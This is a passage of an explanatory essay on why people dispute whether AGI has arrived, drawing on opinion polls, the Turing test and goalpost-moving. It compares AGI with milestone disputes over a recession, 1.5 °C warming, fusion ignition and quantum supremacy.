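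Members of the public use different criteria. In March 2023, Dupont, Wride and colleagues at the polling company Public First asked Americans which abilities would show that an AI had matched human intelligence. According to *What does the public think about AI?* (2023), their report on the poll, 47 percent chose holding a conversation with a human, 43 percent creativity and 40 percent discovering a new scientific idea. Another 12 percent thought an AI could never match people. A chatbot of the time could satisfy someone whose only criterion was conversation while still being far from discovering a new scientific idea.

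People also rate AI differently depending on the ability in question. YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump?* reports a July 2026 poll that asked 1,110 American adults whether AI was better or worse than humans at different kinds of question. On factual knowledge, 44 percent said AI was better and 18 percent said it was worse. The figures were 33 and 28 percent for complex reasoning, and 25 and 37 percent for creativity. People who treat creativity as the essence of human intelligence are therefore likely to judge AI differently from those who go by factual knowledge.

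### Cases that nobody had thought about

The model also assumes that people have a threshold before they need one, but often they don't. In 1945 the philosopher Friedrich Waismann used the term "open texture" to describe how even a word people apply easily, such as "cat", leaves unforeseen cases undecided. If a cat grew to a gigantic size or came back to life after it died, the usual rules for the word wouldn't settle whether it was still a cat, because nobody who learned them expected such an animal.

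Waismann distinguished this from the vagueness of a word like "pink", which a more exact rule could remove. More exact rules for "cat" would settle some unclear cases but never all of them, because nobody can list in advance everything that might turn up.

Voyager 1 encountered such a case in August 2012, when the particles around it changed but the magnetic field kept its direction. Physicists had never needed to decide whether the particles or the field direction defined the heliopause.

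ChatGPT, released in November 2022, was a similar surprise. It was below human level in most ways, but Toner thinks it was clearly "general" in a sense that no AI had been before large language models. People had used "general" and "human-level" almost interchangeably because humans were their only example of general intelligence. Toner believes "AGI" stopped being useful around then, but people kept the term for something else and coined "general-purpose artificial intelligence" for the new systems.

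Such cases keep appearing. An AI model might solve a hard problem in only one attempt out of fifty, but each attempt costs a few pence and a program can check the answers. Or a thousand copies working together might run an office that no single copy could run. People can disagree about whether the ability is present in either case. Researchers who defined AGI by comparison with a person had little reason to consider this, because people cannot be copied.

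In the threshold model, the approach of the event only reveals differences that people had all along. With open texture, it creates them, because people form their views when the odd case appears. One way to test which explanation was right would have been to describe some strange systems to people in 2010 and ask which would count as AGI. If their answers had already diverged, the differences were only hidden, but if most people had no opinion, the later disputes were new. An early definition would have exposed the hidden differences, but it could not have covered systems that nobody had imagined.

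### More people with more to gain

When AGI was far off, little depended on its definition, so a researcher could choose one for a conference paper and others could ignore it. Once a claim that AGI has arrived can affect investment, regulation or a company's reputation, more people have reasons to care how it is defined, and those reasons differ.

Two of Toner's readers blamed the confusion on this. The first remembered fairly standard definitions from about a decade earlier and suspected people were blurring them because it was useful to claim AI had already met them. The other thought "AGI" and "superintelligence" had become weapons, and that it was naive to expect agreeing on their meaning to help. Neither offered evidence about anyone's motives. But people can also argue this way in good faith. Plunkett and Sundell's two cooks disagreed honestly over "spicy" because the answer would affect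 how they seasoned the dish.

In the model, conflicting interests would make thresholds vary more near the event than long before it. Those who benefit from an early announcement would settle on low thresholds, and those who benefit from a late one would settle on high thresholds. Some people may also change a threshold they already had, which is a different process.

Higher stakes also bring in newcomers. In a 2023 poll, Dupont and colleagues found that 27 percent of Americans had first heard of AI within the previous year. A hundred specialists form 4,950 pairs and a thousand people form 499,500, so ten times as many participants can have about a hundred times as many quarrels, even if the share of pairs who disagree stays the same. Someone who judges contention by the number of arguments they see will overestimate how much it has grown.

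### Is there a survey that shows the rise?

To test the model properly, researchers would need to ask the same kind of people every year, in the same words, whether AGI exists. No published survey seems to have done this. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026) points out that comparable data on opinions about AI over long periods is rare in general.

The closest test of the model comes from Public First, which asked Americans in both 2023 and 2024 when an AI as smart as a human was likely to be first developed. In Dupont, Ali and colleagues' 2024 edition of *What does the public think about AI?*, 28 percent answered that it had already happened. The 2023 report gives two figures for the same answer, 28 percent in its summary and 21 percent in its main text. If we count everyone else as saying no, the chance that two randomly chosen Americans disagreed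 was 40 percent in 2024 and either 40 or 33 percent in 2023. The model implies that disagreement rises as AI improves, so it passes this test only if 21 percent is the correct figure for 2023.

The lower one is slightly better supported. The 2023 summary also puts the average expected date before 2030, while the main text puts the median in the 2030s. The 2024 report says that 56 percent of people in 2023 expected such an AI by the end of the 2030s, which fits the main text better. Even so, two polls about a year apart would be weak evidence of a trend. Public First's *What does the public think about AI?* (2025) reports that just over 21 percent of Americans expected AGI before the end of the decade, but this is a forecast and does not extend the series.

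YouGov has a much longer series. It polled slightly over 1,000 American adults in each of 11 waves between January 2021 and December 2025, according to Our World in Data's *Robot intelligence survey* (2026). One statement respondents could choose was that most robots had already become more intelligent than humans. Someone who believes that a chatbot has overtaken people could still reject that statement, because most robots do jobs like welding car doors or vacuuming floors. We could therefore learn little about AGI from either a rise or a flat line in the answers.

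Small changes in a survey question's wording can greatly change people's forecasts. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat et al., 2024) describes a repeated survey on AI and morality run by the Sentience Institute, a non-profit research organisation. In the survey's 2023 results, summarised in *Public opinion on AI safety*, the median American expected AI with "general intelligence" in two years but "human-level AI" in five, although many researchers would treat the two as nearly equivalent. The median for superintelligence was also five years, even though most definitions make it far harder to reach than human-level AI. A pollster who switched between these terms from one wave to the next could easily mistake the effect of the new wording for a change of opinion.

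Another approach is to hold AI fixed and vary the standard, rather than follow AI over time. YouGov did this by accident in its July 2026 poll when it asked whether AI could think better or worse than various people. "Better" led "worse" by 45 points for an average toddler, 40 for an elementary school student, 27 for a high school student, 2 for a computer programmer and 1 for a college professor. Opinion was more evenly divided when the standard was higher, roughly as the model predicts.

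This is only a snapshot, however, and the answers reflected more than views about AI. Democrats and Republicans were each much more likely to say that AI was smarter than the other party's members than to say it was smarter than their own. Heavy users of AI also rated it more highly than people who rarely or never used it. They may know it better, or they may use it because they already thought well of it.

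The largest problem with public polls is that many respondents don't follow the subject. In 2023, a quarter of a century after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, only 54 percent of Americans identified chess as something AI could do at a human level. Under the formula, that would be almost the maximum possible disagreement about a milestone that no specialist disputes. Some respondents may simply have left a box unticked. In an older British poll by YouGov, 21 percent said robots had already overtaken humans in intelligence, 38 percent thought they would in time, and 20 percent doubted they ever would. The long agreement that human-level AI lay in the future was probably among people who paid attention to AI, so a survey would have to track those people to show the agreement breaking down.

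## Do people move the standard as it is about to be met?

The model in the previous section kept everyone's threshold fixed, so people could disagree only because their thresholds had differed all along. People who think AI has met the standard often give a less charitable explanation. They say their opponents keep moving the goalposts by raising the standard when AI is about to meet it.

### An old complaint

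The writer Pamela McCorduck complained in *Machines Who Think*, her 1979 history of AI, that whenever somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, critics replied that this wasn't thinking. Her observation became known as the AI effect. The computer scientist Larry Tesler had made a similar point around 1970, when he said that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. Under that definition, no machine could ever be intelligent, because any ability a machine achieved would stop counting as intelligence.

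Chess is the usual example. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and that it might be bored with chess and prefer to talk about poetry. In February 1996 Deep Blue won a game against Garry Kasparov, but not the match. Hofstadter told the New York Times that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't.

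Douglas Hofstadter plainly changed his standard when a machine was about to meet it, but it is hard to see what else he should have concluded. Deep Blue could not talk about poetry or anything else, so his guess that beating anyone at chess would take general intelligence must have been wrong.

Most versions of the complaint that people move the standard don't identify anyone who changed their mind. Musser wrote in September 2026, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, that the field redrew the boundary between human and machine after chess, Go and chatbots, each time to keep the two apart. But the standard can also seem to move when different people in the field speak at different times, even if none of them has changed their mind.

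In the threshold model, doubters as a group can seem to ask for more and more even though nobody has changed their threshold. Suppose again that thresholds average 100 with a standard deviation of 10. When AI is at level 80, nearly everyone denies that it is AGI, and the average threshold of those who deny it is about 101. At level 100, half of them still deny it, and their average is 108. At level 110, the average among the remaining doubters is 115. The average rises because people with lower thresholds stop denying that AI is AGI. To show that people moved the standard, one has to compare what the same person said before and after AI improved.

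### What happened to the Turing test

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a game in which an interrogator exchanges text messages with a person and a machine, each trying to convince the interrogator that it is the human. If interrogators can't reliably tell which is which, the machine passes. Turing argued that we would then have no grounds for calling the person intelligent but not the machine. The game became the best-known test of machine intelligence, and no machine passed the full version for 75 years.

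For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 participants from Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. An interrogator chatted with a person and an AI system side by side for up to five minutes, then said which was human. The analysis covered 1,023 such games, with a median of eight messages each.

Some of the AI systems received only brief instructions and useful background information. Others were also told to adopt the persona of a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who used slang, mostly wrote fewer than five words at a time and didn't pretend to know much. For comparison, the researchers included GPT-4o, an older model, and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s.

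| AI system | Chosen as the human by undergraduates | By Prolific workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Jones and Bergen registered their hypotheses in advance. They counted a system as passing if interrogators did not choose it as the human significantly less than half the time. On its own this rule is lenient, because almost any machine could pass in a small enough study. So they used ELIZA to check that interrogators could spot a weak machine. GPT-4.5 with the persona also met a stricter standard, because interrogators chose it significantly more often than the real person.

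Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of correctly identifying the human after five minutes. GPT-4.5 met that standard even without the persona, as interrogators identified the human 64 percent of the time.

The main objections to the test were raised long before 2025, which suggests that people did not simply change the standard once it was met. Critics argued in 1964, and again in 1995, that human judges are too easily fooled. Others thought the test was too hard, because only the machine has to deceive the judge.

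Jones and Bergen had also expressed doubts about the test as a measure of intelligence before the pass. Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, reported on a public online version in which the best GPT-4 prompt succeeded in 49.7 percent of games, compared with 66 percent for human participants. They acknowledged the test's "known limitations as a test of intelligence" and defended it as a way to study deception. Two years later, after a clear pass, they took much the same view, calling the test a measure of humanlikeness and not a direct measure of intelligence. Others gave the result more weight. A *Nature* comment excerpted in Conffab's *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) cited the 73 percent as evidence for its case.

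Some sceptics asked for a harder version of the Turing test long before a machine passed the five-minute one. In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no machine would pass the test by 2029, under rules that gave each judge two hours with each candidate. A sceptic who insists on those rules today hasn't moved the standard. It is harder to know how many people lost faith in the five-minute test only because a machine had passed it, since nobody appears to have asked the same researchers before and after it happened.

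### When a test deserves to be dropped

The results give reasons to doubt that the five-minute test measures intelligence. Giving GPT-4.5 a persona raised its score from 36 to 73 percent, although the model was the same. ELIZA did about as well as GPT-4o, which can write essays and computer programs. Some interrogators chose ELIZA as the human because it was rude or sarcastic, which they didn't expect from an AI.

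Jones and Bergen don't think the persona makes the pass less genuine, because people also wrote ELIZA's rules, and a model's ability to adopt a persona on request is part of what makes it flexible. They add that superficial tricks can't fully explain the pass, because the machine has to seem more human than the person it is up against. This is a good answer to the charge of cheating, but it doesn't show that the score tracks intelligence, because a less intelligent machine with a more humanlike manner could still beat a more intelligent one.

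The philosopher Imre Lakatos studied a similar problem in mathematics. His book *Proofs and Refutations* (1976) follows a class arguing over a formula for polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces:

V − E + F = 2

where V is the number of corners, E the number of edges and F the number of faces. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside has twice as many of each, which gives 4.

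One can save the formula by declaring that the hollow cube isn't a real polyhedron, a move Lakatos called monster-barring. This doesn't explain why the formula failed, and the next counterexample will have to be excluded too. A picture frame with mitred corners, for example, gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0 rather than 2.

It is better to find the step where the proof fails. The proof begins by removing one face and stretching the rest flat, as if the solid were made of rubber. This works for an ordinary cube but not for the hollow cube or the picture frame. Mathematicians can restrict the formula to solids that can be flattened this way. This condition explains both failures, and anyone can apply it to new solids.

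A sceptic who says that GPT-4.5's pass doesn't count because GPT-4.5 is only a machine is barring a monster. Another might say that the test assumed only a general intelligence could seem human for five minutes, and that the scores for ELIZA and the persona cast doubt on this. That sceptic has found the faulty step in the argument. Hofstadter did the same with chess when he gave up the assumption that only a general intelligence could play it well. The comparison with geometry is limited, because anyone can check whether a solid stretches flat, but people may never agree on which assumption about intelligence was wrong.

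### Shifting a standard without noticing

People can also shift a standard unintentionally. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed 21 Harvard students 1,000 dots, one at a time, and asked whether each was blue. The dots ranged from very purple to very blue, and for the first 200 trials half came from the blue end. For one group that share then fell to 6 percent, and those students began to call dots blue that they had earlier said were not blue.

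The shift also occurred when the researchers warned students that blue dots would become rarer, and when they told students to be consistent and offered $10 to the five who were most consistent. The money seems to have reduced the shift but not removed it. In further experiments, students who saw fewer threatening faces began to find milder ones threatening, and students who saw fewer unethical research proposals began to reject ambiguous ones.

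Impressive feats by machines are becoming more common, so this result doesn't apply directly to achievements in AI. A less famous experiment in the same paper is more relevant. The researchers split 22 participants into two groups and, for one group, raised the share of blue dots from 6 to 50 percent. That group became less likely to call a given dot blue. Similarly, someone who sees machines do clever things every day might stop counting the lesser ones as clever. The main result may apply better to machines' mistakes. As glaring errors become rare, people may start to treat small ones as proof that a machine doesn't really understand. Both effects would raise the standard for AGI without anyone intending it.

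These are only analogies, since the students saw each dot for half a second and had no written definition of blue, whereas someone judging AGI can reread a definition. Rarity also doesn't always widen a category. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) noted that in most visual search experiments, people become less willing to call an ambiguous item a target when targets are rare.

The psychologists Santoro and Monin studied reactions to AI in *The AI Effect* (2023). In their main test, according to Stanford's business school, about 800 people read either an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or one about how remarkable trees are, then rated how essential 20 attributes were to being human. Those who had read about AI gave higher ratings to attributes that people consider distinctively human, such as personality, morality and relationships.

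The interrogators in the Turing test may have had similar ideas about what sets humans apart. They made small talk in 61 percent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent. Jones and Bergen suggest that, now that computers excel at logic and arithmetic, people may see social intelligence as the human quality that is hardest to imitate.

If someone thinks AGI must have everything essential to a human being, the effect Santoro and Monin found could make that person's definition more demanding with each advance. But the study's participants did not judge a machine or decide what would count as AGI, and they gave their ratings just after reading one article. Santoro and Monin leave open whether people will eventually get used to advances in AI or keep finding new ways to distinguish themselves from machines.

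### Choosing the criteria to fit the candidate

In 2005 the psychologists Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen asked people to assess a man and a woman for the job of police chief. One applicant was streetwise and the other well educated, and the researchers varied which was which. Participants tended to decide that the job called for whichever credentials the man had, although they did not credit him with more of either quality. The bias disappeared when participants committed to criteria before learning the applicants' sex.

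AI's uneven abilities make this kind of reasoning easy. Someone who already wants to say AGI has arrived can choose coding as the criterion, and someone who wants to deny it can choose learning on the job. The parallel isn't exact, because Uhlmann and Cohen's participants made up a standard when they needed one rather than abandoning one they had announced. Many people probably do the same when first asked whether a chatbot is AGI. The experiments were also small, and hiring is a different task from judging a technology.

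People's existing beliefs can cause this kind of bias even without wishful thinking. In 2019 the psychologist Charles Ebersole gave parents and prospective parents results from studies comparing day care with care at home. They tended to criticise the method of any study that contradicted them, unless they had said beforehand which method was better. Their judgements followed their existing beliefs rather than their hopes. Similarly, a sceptic who turns against a test after a machine passes it may have nothing to gain or fear, and may just be confident that AGI is a long way off.

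### Lowering the standard

People who benefit from announcing that a milestone has been reached have a reason to make the standard easier. In 2014 the University of Reading announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test after it convinced 33 percent of the judges at an event the university had organised. The chatbot posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which gave it an excuse for poor English and gaps in its knowledge. The organisers took their 30 percent threshold from Turing's prediction about how well machines would do by the year 2000. But that prediction didn't set a level at which machines would count as intelligent, and most of the judges at the event weren't fooled.

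Standards for AGI have also become easier to meet in some respects, as when common definitions dropped physical skill. Musser thinks that AI companies, which once faced a field that kept machines and humans apart, are now trying to erase that distinction. He cites OpenAI's suggestion that AGI might have arrived or be imminent with its Astra model in September 2026. The companies have a lot at stake, including investment and, in OpenAI's case, a contract with Microsoft that gave AGI financial consequences.

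Even if OpenAI has a motive to lower its standard, critics who say it has done so need to show that it now accepts less than the definition of AGI in its 2018 charter requires.

Some people may be raising the standard while others lower it. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that many people who say "AGI" now mean what he would call superintelligence, or want to know whether the machine is conscious. He argues that AGI arrived when machines acquired language, so he may have his own reasons to object to a higher standard.

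### Telling revision from evasion

Checking whether a requirement was on record before the result helps show whether the standard has moved. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system shouldn't need the whole internet to learn. François Chollet had already made efficient learning central to his definition of intelligence in 2019, three years before ChatGPT, so this requirement doesn't appear to be an excuse to dismiss today's models. Kapor's requirement of two-hour interviews was also on record beforehand.

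A revision can be justified even when its timing and the reviser's interests look suspicious. Ed Stone called a change in the magnetic field around Voyager 1 critical to showing that it had reached interstellar space, then dropped the requirement months later, when NASA had an exciting announcement to make. He had a good reason, though, because the field had only been a substitute for a plasma measurement that Gurnett's group had since supplied.

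A reason like Stone's should hold whichever side it helps. For AGI, we can check this by applying the new requirement to people. If a sceptic says a machine must make a major scientific discovery to count as generally intelligent, nearly everyone alive would fail the same test. The requirement might be sensible for superintelligence, but it can't be part of a definition based on ordinary human ability.

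It also matters whether the result changes the sceptic's mind about the machine at all. Suppose Viktor thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a new model is AGI, and a separate 30 percent chance that a certain test is so flawed that the model would pass it regardless. If the test is sound, only AGI can pass. The chance of a pass is then

0.30 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.335

After a pass, the probability that the test is flawed rises to 0.30 ÷ 0.335, or about 90 percent, so Viktor can reasonably suspect the test much more. But the probability that the model is AGI also rises, to 0.05 ÷ 0.335, or about 15 percent. If he blames the test every time and keeps his probability of AGI at 5 percent, he is no longer learning from the results.

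Someone who rejects a test can say what result they would accept instead, and then keep to it. George Gloeckler and Lennard Fisk named such a result in their test for Voyager 1. They kept dissenting even though the magnetic field stayed stable, so they owe their colleagues an explanation of what was wrong with their test.

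## How did such disputes run in economics, climate science and physics?

Gloeckler and Fisk named a test for Voyager 1 in advance, but the argument continued after the test. Other fields have also disputed milestones, in some cases with a standing committee to decide and in others with no judge. Four recent disputes, two of which are still going on, concerned an American recession, the 1.5 °C limit on global warming, a fusion experiment and a quantum computer.

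### The American recession of 2022

Economists had two ways of recognising a recession long before 2022. The simpler one is to look for two consecutive quarters of falling real gross domestic product (GDP), which is the value of what an economy produces, adjusted for inflation. Wall, in *How Economists Define and Determine Recessions*, calls this the Shiskin rule, after the statistician Julius Shiskin. Wall describes the rule as a rough way of applying the definition of a recession, and says the press and some dictionaries came to treat it as the definition itself.

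The other way is to wait for the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private non-profit organisation whose committee of economists dates the peaks and troughs of the American economy. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure* defines a recession as a significant decline in activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. A decline that falls short on one of these criteria can still qualify if it is extreme on another, so the collapse of spring 2020 counted as a recession even though it lasted only two months. The committee looks at six monthly series, including employment, industrial production and personal income without government transfers, and has no fixed rule for weighing them.

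Most recessions meet both standards, but in 2022 people had to choose between them. GDP had fallen at an annual rate of 1.6 percent in the first quarter, and another fall looked possible. On 21 July, before the next figure was due, President Biden's economists argued in *How Do Economists Determine Whether the Economy Is in a Recession* (2022) that even a second fall would probably not mean a recession. Employers had added 1.1 million jobs in the second quarter, and unemployment had stayed at 3.6 percent for four months. On 28 July the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the agency that compiles GDP, reported that the economy had shrunk again, at an annual rate of 0.9 percent.

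Critics accused the White House of changing the definition ahead of the November midterm elections, a charge that Snopes' *Did the White House Change the Definition of ‘Recession’* traced to the 21 July post. The White House had not invented the NBER's definition, but its economists went too far in calling it official. Conversable Economist's *Is a Recession Defined as Two Negative Quarters* (2022) points out that the US government has no approved definition of a recession. Econbrowser's *Lessons in Why We Don’t Judge Recessions on the Basis of GDP* (2024) quotes a defender of the two-quarter rule who also went too far, saying that people had understood recessions this way for 100 years, although the official quarterly GDP series only begins in 1947.

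Much of this was a verbal dispute by Chalmers's test. Without the word "recession", both sides could still have agreed that measured GDP had fallen twice and that employers were hiring quickly. The remaining factual question would have been whether the economy as a whole was shrinking, and GDP was not the only evidence on that. Gross domestic income (GDI) adds up the incomes that people and firms earn by producing the goods and services that GDP measures, so in principle the two are equal. BEA (2022) first estimated that GDI had grown at an annual rate of 1.4 percent in the second quarter, then cut this to 0.1 percent, while its estimate for GDP was −0.6 percent.

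Two years later the GDP figure changed too, when fuller data in BEA's *2024 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2024) turned the fall of 0.6 percent into a rise of 0.3 percent. It was the only quarter from 2019 to 2023 whose direction changed. That left one falling quarter instead of two, and Axios' *About that 2022 "technical recession"* (2024) called the earlier result "a statistical illusion". By January 2026 the estimate had risen again, to 0.6 percent, according to *Real Gross Domestic Product* on FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. It may change again, because BEA's *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026) scheduled another update, starting on 30 September 2026, that reopens every quarter back to the start of 2021.

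A precise rule gives stable results only if its data are stable. An annual rate of −0.6 percent means output fell by about 0.15 percent during the quarter, and the average revision in the 2024 update was half as large as the reported fall. GDP figures can also fail to show a recession. In December 2008, the NBER announced that a recession had begun a year earlier, although reported GDP had not yet fallen for two consecutive quarters. Equitable Growth's *Is the U.S. economy in a recession* (2022) recounts that later revisions did show the economy shrinking in that period.

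The economist Frankel (2024), in *BEA revision confirms no recession in 2022*, saw the change to the 2022 figure as vindicating the NBER. It supported the committee's position, but that position never depended on it, because a fall of 0.15 percent alongside rapid hiring would hardly have been a significant decline even without the revision.

The NBER announces peaks and troughs, so it never formally ruled that there was no recession in 2022. It just didn't announce a peak for that year, and by October 2025 the latest peak on its list was still February 2020. Since its committee began work in 1978, it has announced peaks 4 to 12 months after they occurred and troughs 8 to 21 months after. By the spring of 2023, more time had passed since early 2022 without an announcement than the committee had ever taken to announce a peak. The committee waits so long because early data are unreliable, and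 it has never changed a date it has announced.

The committee has no legal power to make anyone accept its decisions. Econlib's *Is there an official definition* objects that its members are only giving their opinions, however well informed. But the Commerce Department has published the NBER's dates since 1961, without endorsing them, and the government offers no rival list. In The Dispatch, the economist Brian Riedl attributed the committee's standing to the fact that it generally speaks for a broad consensus of economists. That standing was also evident in the 2022 disagreement, which was partly about what the committee would decide. The Congressional Research Service's *Is the U.S. Economy in a Recession* (2022) reported that economists and policymakers disagreed about whether the NBER would eventually declare a recession.

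### When has the world warmed by 1.5 °C?

In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments agreed to hold global warming well below 2 °C above pre-industrial levels and to try to limit it to 1.5 °C. But the treaty doesn't specify how to determine when warming has reached 1.5 °C, including which years count as pre-industrial and how many years of temperatures to average. Averaging matters because natural swings such as El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, can push a single year well above the trend.

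The year 2024 was probably the first calendar year more than 1.5 °C warmer than the 1850 to 1900 average. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO, 2025) combined six datasets and estimated the difference at 1.55 °C, plus or minus 0.13 °C. Four of the datasets showed warming above 1.5 °C and two did not, according to UN Bahrain's *Confirmed*. The WMO added that one such year did not mean the world had missed the Paris goal, which concerns temperatures over decades.

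The longer-term standard was already on record, so this was not a case of moving the standard just as the world met it. In its 2021 report, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, defined future levels of warming by 20-year averages and dated the crossing of each level to the middle of the 20 years. The drawback is that nobody can calculate the average until ten years after the crossing date.

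*Approaching 1.5°C* (Betts, Belcher and colleagues, 2024) compared this method with several others by checking when each would have shown the world passing earlier levels of warming.

| Measure of warming | Level in 2022 | Year it passed 1.0 °C | When people could know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the last 20 years | 1.03 °C | 2011 | 2021 |
| Average of the last 10 years | 1.15 °C | 2012 | 2017 |
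| End of a 30-year trend line | 1.23 °C | 2013 | Without the wait |
| Warming caused by humans | 1.26 °C | 2012 | Without the wait |
| Ten past years and ten forecast years | 1.23 to 1.31 °C | 2011 or 2014 | Without the wait |

All the measures put the crossing of 1.0 °C within about five years of each other, even counting a version of the trend line that uses a different dataset and gives 2016. They put the crossing of 0.5 °C between 1982 and 1988. In the threshold model, interpretations this close would produce only a short dispute. Most of the dates differ by less than the time it takes to determine them.

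Betts's group, mostly from the UK's Met Office, still thought the disagreement could do harm. The University of Leeds' *Leaders must agree on how to measure 1.5 °C of global warming* reported the group's argument that governments had no formally agreed measure of current warming. Betts warned through the University of Exeter that people might be distracted and confused just when action became more urgent. His group wanted a quick measure that matched the IPCC's 20-year averages, since a different method could make 1.5 °C seem to arrive earlier or later than the IPCC had projected. They proposed averaging the last ten years of observations with a forecast for the next ten.

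This removes the wait, but half of the evidence has yet to happen. For 2022, the last ten years averaged 1.15 °C. To reach the group's highest figure of 1.31 °C, the forecast decade must have averaged about

2 × 1.31 − 1.15 = 1.47 °C

Other projections gave a combined figure of 1.23 to 1.25 °C, so anyone who distrusts the forecast can reject a ruling based on it. A large volcanic eruption could also cool the following decade and make the ruling look premature. The ordinary 20-year average takes longer to produce a ruling, but that ruling is harder to reject.

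A single hot year can warn that a warming threshold is near, even though it doesn't determine whether the threshold has been crossed. The preprint *An early warning of the risks of crossing global warming thresholds* estimates that, under current policies, the first year above 1.5 °C could occur as many as 12 years before long-term warming reaches that level. Three individual years above 1.5 °C would make it very likely that human-caused warming had reached 1.5 °C. So far, only 2024 has clearly exceeded it. The WMO put 2025 at about 1.44 °C, and most estimates of long-term warming were then around 1.4 °C.

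Some researchers instead dispute the baseline for measuring warming. In 2024 Malcolm McCulloch and colleagues used the chemistry of long-lived Caribbean sponges to argue that warming began earlier than the usual baseline assumes and had reached 1.7 °C by about 2020. Other climate scientists doubted that sponges from one region could represent the whole planet. If governments adopted an earlier, cooler baseline, the world would count as having passed 1.5 °C years ago, even though today's temperature would be the same.

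In 2026 the main climate agencies agree that long-term warming has not yet reached 1.5 °C, though governments do not appear to have adopted a formal measure of it. If warming reaches that level in 2030, a 20-year average will confirm it around 2040.

### Fusion ignition

The National Ignition Facility, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, fires 192 laser beams into a small metal cylinder. This produces X-rays that crush a capsule about the size of a peppercorn, and the hydrogen inside begins to fuse into helium, as it does in the Sun. Many physicists use "ignition" to mean the point at which the fuel heats itself faster than it loses heat, so that the reaction spreads through the fuel.

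In 1997 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, used a simpler criterion when it reviewed the plans for the facility. Ignition would mean producing more fusion energy than the laser delivered to the target. Physicists call the ratio of the two the target gain, so the criterion was

fusion energy ÷ laser energy > 1

The laboratory missed its own 2012 target for achieving this. A year later the BBC reported that the facility had passed a fusion milestone, because the reaction had given out more energy than the fuel absorbed. But most of the laser's energy never reaches the fuel, and the reaction had produced less than 1 percent of the energy the laser delivered.

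A much bigger result came on 8 August 2021, when 1.92 megajoules of laser energy produced about 1.37 megajoules of fusion energy, a target gain of about 0.7. The laboratory said at first that it was on the threshold of ignition. A year later its researchers claimed ignition in a peer-reviewed paper, on the grounds that the fuel had met nine versions of a self-heating criterion derived from the physicist John Lawson's work in the 1950s. They acknowledged in the same paper that they had not reached a target gain of 1. By then, attempts to repeat the shot had produced at most about half as much energy.

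For sixteen months, whether the facility had achieved ignition depended on which respectable definition a physicist used. On 5 December 2022 the laser delivered 2.05 megajoules and the reaction produced 3.15, a gain of about 1.5. The US Department of Energy announced ignition eight days later.

| Fusion energy compared with | First exceeded |
|---|---|
| Energy the fuel absorbed | Autumn 2013 |
| Heat the fuel lost, by Lawson's criterion | August 2021 |
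| Laser energy delivered to the target | December 2022 |
| Electricity the laser used | Not yet |

Most of the remaining argument was about the last row. The laser drew roughly 300 megajoules from the grid to deliver 2.05, so the experiment consumed about a hundred times as much energy as the reaction released. Critics objected to headlines about "net energy", and they were right that the result was far from a working power station. But the Department of Energy had claimed ignition, and the 1997 criterion did not include the electricity drawn from the grid. The critics were disputing how much the milestone mattered, which did not require denying that the laboratory had reached it.

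The ruling has held. The laboratory exceeded a target gain of 1 again in July 2023 and several times afterwards. In April 2025 it produced 8.6 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.08 megajoules of laser energy, a gain of just over 4. Some physicists still date ignition to August 2021 because they define it by self-heating. The difference is easy to explain and matters little now that the facility meets both criteria.

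### Quantum supremacy

The physicist John Preskill introduced the term "quantum supremacy" in 2012 for the point at which quantum computers can do things that ordinary, or classical, computers cannot. He didn't require the task to be useful or specify how long a classical computer would have to take for the task to count as one it "cannot" do.

In October 2019 a Google team claimed to have reached this point with Sycamore, a chip with 53 working qubits, the quantum counterparts of a computer's bits. They put the chip through a random sequence of operations and read out a string of 53 zeros and ones, then repeated this a million times. Quantum mechanics makes some strings more likely than others, and a classical computer has to do an enormous calculation to find out which. To check that the chip was producing more than noise, the team used the score

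F = 2ⁿ × P − 1

where n is the number of qubits and P is the average probability that a perfect chip would give to the strings that the real one produced. Random guessing scores 0 and a perfect chip scores about 1. Sycamore scored about 0.002, which was low but clearly above zero. For the hardest circuits the team had to estimate this from simpler ones, because a direct check required the very calculation that they believed to be out of reach.

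Google's chip finished the task in about 200 seconds. Google estimated that Summit, then the world's most powerful supercomputer, would need 10,000 years. IBM, which had built Summit and was also making quantum computers, saw a leaked draft of Google's paper and replied two days before the paper was published. Its researchers calculated that Summit would need only two and a half days if it stored the full quantum state on its hard disks. The state consists of 2⁵³ numbers, which take up about 72 petabytes at eight bytes each, and Summit had 250 petabytes of disk space.

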